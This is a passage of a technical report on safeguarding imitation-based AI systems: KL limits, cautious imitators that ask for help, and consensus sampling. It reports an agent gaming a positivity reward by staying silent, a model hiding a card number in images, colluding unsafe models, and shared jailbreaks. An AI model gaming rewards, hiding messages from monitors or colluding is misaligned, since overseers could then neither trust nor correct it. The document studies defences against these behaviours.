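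If Δ is 30 bits, for example, an imitator that only samples from the mixture may have about a one-in-a-billion chance of switching to this policy. An agent whose divergence from the imitator is limited to 21 nats can switch with certainty, then follow the policy indefinitely without diverging further. This explains how Cohen and Hutter can regard pure imitators as fairly safe while warning about agents that stay close to an imitator.

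The agent can wait to act, copying the base without adding any divergence, until something simple and new happens. More training data helps very little, because Δ depends on the data only through which events are still new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular step for the first time is a new event, and some enormous step numbers, such as 10 to the power of a million, have very short descriptions.

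Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator as the base. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could, 1% of the time, carry out a plan that the demonstrator never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit. The danger depends on two further assumptions, that very high reward requires harmful behaviour and that the agent can find the policy. The proof relies on Solomonoff's mixture containing a modified version of every component. A finite pool need not contain these versions, so this proof does not apply if the designer gives up universality. But if the components are language models trained on text from many sources, each may behave like a broad mixture and give some probability to almost any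 simple behaviour.

### The silent teacher

To see whether a real predictor has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as the base. The agent wrote the teacher's part of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. The researchers ended each conversation after 256 tokens and limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

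The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added hardly any divergence. With the 20-nat limit, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With the 10-nat limit, they were silent only part of the time.

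GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the conversation from the system with less freedom to pursue reward. The margins of error were about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over agent with 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over agent with 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
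| Agent with 10 nats over agent with 20 | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the conversation was twice as long but the limit on total divergence stayed the same, the agent gave empty replies about as often with a limit of 10 nats and more often with a limit of 20. This happened even though the average divergence per token was halved, which might be expected to make the agent more like Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

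They also argue that the agents were further from human conversation than from Mixtral. If an agent stays within 10 nats of a distribution and always shows some behaviour, that behaviour must have a probability of at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, under the distribution. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess rather than a measurement, and the argument is weaker for the agents limited to 10 nats because they weren't always silent.

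The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a small total divergence can lock a language model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. But silence is a simple pattern whatever the reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple. It also used only one base model, one reward and seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one run because the agent had learned too little.

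### Responses to the result

When Cohen and colleagues posted about the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader objected that an agent able to predict reward in a new situation can probably also predict normal behaviour there. Another replied that predictions of reward generalise further, because we can recognise that someone has won at chess or cured malaria even if we would never have thought of the steps they took. This reply seems right for goals that are easy to check, and those are also the goals for which a designer might accept unusual methods.

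A third suggestion was to limit the divergence at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries of the conversations. A summary such as "the teacher says nothing" would stand out, even when each silent turn is probable given the previous ones. The comment proposed testing this but reported no results.

Training practice has changed since 2024, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL limit of this kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers of some recent models omit it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites successful large-scale training without it, and calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. Omitting the limit doesn't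 solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because the agent can then move even further from the demonstrator. A better reward would help, because the theorem is a concern only when bad behaviour can earn a high reward.

### Faults that every component shares

If every component would pay the forged order, the mixture is certain to pay it too. Its regret is zero because no component did better. The log N bound therefore doesn't protect against a fault that all the components share, and models from different developers often share faults.

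*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For two closely related models from Meta, the rate was 97%. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so choosing only the best available models may make a pool less varied.

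In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging would reduce it by 53%.

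*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. A Bayes mixture would avoid part of this problem by shifting weight to the best model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and neither a vote nor a mixture provides a way to identify which model to trust on a question that the best one gets wrong.

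Some shared faults come from gaps in the record, as in the example of the two boxes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual guarantees for imitation don't cover these faults. If the accountant phones clients before paying but the record contains only letters, every component learns to pay without calling. Other faults may come from the demonstrators. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that models trained to imitate human text may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A perfect imitator would have this fault too, so comparing it with the demonstrator would not reveal the fault.

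Outsiders can also exploit shared faults. Kalai and colleagues distinguish backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a particular model, from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in many separate models to affect them all, but some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

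### Varied pools and broader demonstrations

A designer can reduce these risks by choosing components with different developers, architectures and training data, so that they are less likely to all have the same fault. When the demonstrations reveal a fault in one component, the mixture can shift its weight to another.

Variety by itself helps a mixture much less in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose each of eight equally weighted components has a 10% chance of obeying forged orders, independently of the others. The chance that all eight obey is one in 100 million, but the chance that at least one does is 57%. The mixture's expected probability of obeying is still 10%, the same as for a single component, because the mixture acts on each component's prediction in proportion to its weight, even when the other seven disagree.

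Broader demonstrations help more directly. If forged orders make up one letter in 100,000, the limit on paying them after a million demonstrations is 69%. If the designer adds practice cases until they make up one in 100, the limit falls to 0.07% for the same total number of demonstrations. When two components each have a fixed response to a case and those responses differ, one such practice case is enough to eliminate the wrong component. The designer can look for these cases by running the components on invented letters, then ask the accountant to answer the ones on which they disagree.

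This search works only if some component already gives the right answer and the designer thinks of the right kind of letter. Practice cases also cannot cover everything, because simple situations that nobody has seen before will keep arising however long the record becomes (Cohen and colleagues' theorem on new events).

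## Combination rules that require agreement or ask for help

A single bad component can make a Bayes mixture take a harmful action. An imitator can reduce this risk by acting only where its components agree. With the eight independent components from the forged-order example, this lowers the chance of obeying the forged order from 10% to one in 100 million. But the components sometimes disagree in ways that leave the imitator without an action, and it must then ask the demonstrator or decline to answer.

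### An imitator that asks when its components disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that learns while it works and can hand any decision to the demonstrator. At each step, it does the following:

1. Calculate the components' posterior weights, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the components by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
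3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept component gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

A smaller α keeps more components and makes the imitator more cautious. The number of kept components never exceeds 1/α.

Suppose component A gives milk probability 0.8 and lemon 0.2, while B gives each 0.5, and the imitator keeps both components. It then chooses each option with the lower of the two probabilities, 0.5 for milk and 0.2 for lemon, and asks for help with the remaining 0.3. If a forged order arrives that A would certainly refuse and B would certainly pay, the lower probability is zero for both replies, so the imitator always asks. A Bayes mixture with equal weights would pay half the time.

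As long as the demonstrator's own policy is among the kept components, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The averaged mixture could still pay a stranger in about 7 replies per million.

Actions that the demonstrator takes occasionally can become more common, because the imitator may choose them itself or ask and receive them as the answer. If it asks with probability θ, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. In the tea example, if A is the demonstrator, lemon has probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is exactly 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.2.

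### The theorems and their assumptions

The theorems assume that the pool contains the demonstrator's policy, that α is less than that policy's prior weight w, and that the demonstrator answers whenever the imitator asks. The pool may be infinite but must be countable.

The chance that the demonstrator's policy ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w. If μ is the probability that this policy gives to the data so far and ξ is the mixture's, the policy's posterior weight is wμ/ξ, which falls below α only if ξ/μ exceeds w/α. When the data come from μ, the expected value of ξ/μ is never above 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a ratio ever exceeds a level c to 1/c. Setting c = w/α gives α/w. With 1,000 equally weighted components and α = 0.00001, the bound is 1%.

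*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same threshold to theories about how the world works. If the true theory is kept, the real probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any kept theory.

A second theorem limits the queries. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |𝒜| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

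The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t would satisfy the theorem and add up to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The cube appears because the proof limits the squared disagreement on the demonstrator's actions, and the imitator sees those actions only when it asks, which contributes another factor of θ.

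For two actions, 1,000 components and α = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem does not rule out a query at every step for any practical length of time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the bound's dependence on α and w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

The third theorem concerns whole events, such as a client losing their savings within the first t steps. It also requires *fairness*, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If an event would have probability P with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability under the imitator (while the true policy stays in the kept set). This bound shrinks to zero as P does, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(log 1/P)³. With the same numbers and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1% or less only if P is below about 10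 to the power of −730 million. In practice, then, the theorem protects only against things the demonstrator never does, for which the bound is zero.

### The travel agency example

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator decides yes or no on four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each component specifies these 12 probabilities, so the pool has 3¹², or 531,441, components. A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times as probable under some other set of preferences as under their own, which happens as soon as a recommendation lacks a feature the client always wants.

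At the start, for each feature, some component gives zero probability to recommendations that leave it out, so the imitator does too. The imitator recommends a restaurant with all four features with probability (1/3)⁴, about 1%, and otherwise asks for help. A Bayes mixture at the same stage would leave out any given feature a third of the time, and could lose a client with its first recommendation.

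The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. Clients make requests at only three steps in eight, so each run had roughly 12,300 requests. The imitator asked for help with an average of 487 of them, or about 4%, with a spread of 53, and no client left in any run. The theorem on queries would have allowed it to ask every time.

The imitator stayed cautious long after it had learned the main pattern. At step 1,000 in one run, the highest-weighted component gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. Other kept components gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

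The example satisfies every assumption exactly, because the pool contains the demonstrator, the 12 probabilities never change, and the clients' requests do not depend on what the imitator does. It shows that an imitator using the rule can ask for help far less often than the theorem permits, but a person's letters would be harder to specify.

### Too many questions, or too few

The number of questions may grow in proportion to 1/w, whereas a Bayes mixture's regret grows only as log(1/w). In the discussion of Michael Cohen's post, Paul Christiano pointed out that in his example, with N components and one unknown catastrophic decision, the only safe course is to ask about all N decisions.

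Cohen agreed, and added that the bound he had proved was worse than 1/w. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because most wrong models would fail to predict even the first paragraph a person writes. Each early answer would therefore eliminate a large share of them. Only models that can predict well but choose not to would remain.

Another participant sketched a rule that asks for help less often, for yes-or-no decisions and components that never vary. Suppose the right component has prior weight at least δ, and the harmful ones have at most ε in total. The system acts if all the remaining components agree, or if one answer's supporters outweigh the other's by more than ε, since harmful components alone can't account for such a lead. Otherwise it asks. While most of the prior weight remains, each question removes about half of it. Later questions remove at least δ each, so the total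 number of questions is around log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With δ equal to one in a million and ε to one in 1,000, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a million. Christiano accepted the argument but thought that ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

The opposite problem arises when no component matches the demonstrator. Suppose A predicts a person's ordinary letters better than B by 0.01 nats per token, but only B would refuse a forged order. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, B drops out of the kept set after about 3,200 tokens of the demonstrator's text. The imitator follows A alone, so it never asks for help and pays the forged order. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that an approximate copy of the demonstrator would still give some protection, but they prove nothing about this case.

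Asking for help also has to be safe. An accountant asked for help may be asleep when a payment is due, and Christiano raised the possibility that many such systems could stop at the same time.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An imitator can also decide when to ask without any prior weights. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor but never learns how risky its own actions were. It aims to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step.

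In general, an algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. A positive result is possible under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense (roughly, a learner could predict its choices with a limited number of mistakes), and an action the mentor took safely in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Then both the rate of asking and the total shortfall from the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) summarises the method as acting when the situation is close to earlier relevant queries, and asking otherwise.

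This approach handles classes too large for a Bayesian calculation, but for letters it depends on the measure of similarity. A good forgery of a court order uses nearly the same words as a genuine one but calls for the opposite reply. The second assumption holds only if the measure picks up whatever distinguishes the two, such as the sender's address.

### A safer base for an agent

The cautious imitator also addresses the problem with agents that stay within a KL limit of a base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's policy is in the kept set, any agent within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. If the base is the averaged mixture, an agent can pay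 a stranger every time with a KL divergence of 11.9 nats. If the base is the cautious imitator, no finite limit allows a payment that the accountant would never make.

Sometimes no action is within the limit, so the agent has to stop or ask for help. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently for large models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a small ensemble might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

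### Consensus sampling

*Consensus sampling*, a method from Kalai and colleagues, combines a handful of existing models when there is no demonstrator to ask. Its inputs are the k models, the number s of them that the designer believes are safe, and a maximum number of attempts R. The designer doesn't need to know which s models are safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete output y.
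2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, three models reply to a forged order, and only C ever pays. The table gives each step of the calculation for s = 2.

| Reply | A | B | C | Average of all three | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
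|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.45 | 84% |
| Request proof | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Pay | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0 | 0% |

The plain average pays 10% of the time, and consensus sampling never does. The values in the sixth column add up to 0.75, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The algorithm therefore abstains 25% of the time with one attempt, 6% with two and under 2% with three.

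The rule guarantees that, for any set of harmful outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

1. In one attempt, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance cancels this average and leaves g(y), the average of the s lowest probabilities.
2. With R attempts, the chance of outputting y is at most R × g(y).
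3. Add this up over all harmful outputs. For each y, the s lowest probabilities have an average no higher than that of any s models chosen in advance, including the s safest. The sum is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models.

The proof doesn't define harm, so it covers harm that no inspector could recognise. But the guarantee depends on s. If B also paid with probability 0.3, the two safest models would have an average risk of 0.15, and a single attempt would pay with exactly that probability.

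The method derives from an algorithm in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). That algorithm corresponds to s = 1. It trains models on separate parts of the data and favours outputs that all the models could have produced, so a text that only one model was trained on is unlikely to be generated.

Consensus sampling also limits how much information a malicious model can communicate. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves as if it drew R outputs from the safe models alone and then let the unsafe models pick one of them or force an abstention. A choice among these R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With four attempts (R = 4), that is about 2.3 bits, far too few for a credit card number, although the bits could add up over repeated requests.

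### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested this with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a 20-digit card number in images that looked normal, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 images. For 30 prompts, the plain average would return such an image a third of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Abstained | Returned a hidden number | Abstention that the formula predicts |
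|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The last column follows from the set-up, because the third source gives probability 1 to its own image and zero to all others. Two draws in three are therefore ordinary images, and each passes with probability 3/4. With only 30 prompts, zero failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works, not as a test against a clever attacker. The two ordinary sources were also identical, which avoids the method's main difficulty.

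In a second experiment, the sources produced strings of 64 binary digits, and one source hid a message of 1 to 16 digits. The algorithm suppressed long messages much more than short ones, because short messages often appear by chance. An ordinary source produces any given one-digit message half the time.

### The need for overlap

The safe models must give similar probabilities to the same outputs for the algorithm to answer often. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the probability that the algorithm abstains after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for ten attempts.

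Two models overlap much less on long texts than on single words, because small differences multiply. If they overlap by 90% at every word, they overlap by at most 0.7% over replies of 1,000 words. If the third model assigns no probability to the outputs they share, the algorithm needs at least about 210 attempts to answer half the time, and the limit on risk is then 210 times the safe models' average. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator would have the same trouble. With both models in its kept set and one word per action, it would ask for help on about one word in ten.

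Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, as Vyas and colleagues found in models trained by identical methods. They suggest steering the models towards a common standard. For example, large models could give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer, and could then check the result.

Requiring agreement is much easier when answers are short. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families the same questions and accepted an answer only if all four gave it.

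| Test | Accuracy if always answering | Share of questions with unanimous answers | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70.2% of the time on the broader MMLU-Pro, because the models often made the same error.

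### A variant that always answers

*Reliable consensus sampling*, from December 2025, removes the option to abstain. As *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes it, the algorithm stores every rejected output. After R rejections, it selects up to s outputs, choosing those that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the models that favour it most, counting only as many models as the designer believes are unsafe. It then returns the output with the highest total.

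The paper's limit on risk is

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds and ρ is the risk of the final selection. The paper calls the second term negligible because Z is positive and R can grow. But (1 − Z)ᴿ is exactly the probability that the original algorithm would abstain, and in the paper's own experiments that was 72%. At that rate, the limit on risk is only as good as the final selection.

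The final selection can be worse than a plain average. Suppose two of three models are safe but spread their probability over thousands of replies, with almost no overlap, while the third always writes the same harmful reply. With two attempts and s = 2, the algorithm rejects nearly everything and stores both outputs. The third model gives the harmful reply a higher probability than either safe model gives any of its replies, so the algorithm selects the harmful reply whenever it is one of the two outputs. This happens 5/9 of the time (56%), compared with 33% for the plain average. The original algorithm would almost always abstain.

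A better selection rule can't fully escape this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a rule that never abstains can't guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, whichever models those are. The factor 1/Z is huge when the models overlap very little.

The experiments with the variant used simulated unsafe models and 8,000 repetitions. The percentages in the table are averages over several settings.

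| Unsafe models | Algorithm | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | Original | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
| Acting separately | Variant | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 |
| Colluding | Variant | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |

The paper reports a fivefold gain in safety because its score counts only answers from safe models, so an abstention lowers the score as much as an answer from an unsafe model. Per request, the variant returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models, but a higher share of the answers it gave came from safe models, 83% against 72% when the unsafe models acted separately.

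Neither figure measures harm directly. Consensus sampling may accept a reply from an unsafe model because the safe models would have written it too, as when model C refuses the forged order. The results therefore support using the variant when a missing answer is a serious problem and a bad one is tolerable, which isn't the accountant's situation.

### Comparison with the Bayes mixture

| | Bayes mixture | Cautious imitator | Consensus sampling | Variant that always answers |
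|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | At most log N above the best component's | No limit on every sequence | No limit on every sequence | No limit on every sequence |
| Act that only one component ever takes | Possible | Impossible if another component is in the kept set | Impossible if s is below k | Possible |
| Computation for a reply | One model writes | Every kept component runs at each step | Up to R drafts, all k models score each | As for consensus sampling, plus a small selection step |
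| When components disagree | Acts anyway | Asks | Rejects, and may abstain | Acts anyway |

The first two rows conflict because, if one component sometimes pays a stranger and another never does, dominance requires a positive probability of paying, while agreement requires a probability of zero. An agreement rule can therefore have infinite log loss, because it may give zero probability to a reply that the demonstrator then writes.

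One system can still use both kinds of rule, since predicting and acting are separate tasks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator takes its posterior weights from Bayes' rule and requires agreement only for its actions. Consensus sampling doesn't learn from demonstrations, so it can't favour a model that resembles the demonstrator, but it also can't discard a slightly worse predictor that is the only one to refuse forged orders.

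For letters, a designer could require agreement only on the most important decisions and let a mixture write the rest. Whether to pay is a yes-or-no question, on which safe models can overlap almost completely. Once the models agree to refuse, a Bayes mixture can choose the words without requiring agreement on each one. This protects the clients' money from a single bad component, but it doesn't protect against harm hidden in the wording. Protecting against that would require agreement on the whole letter.
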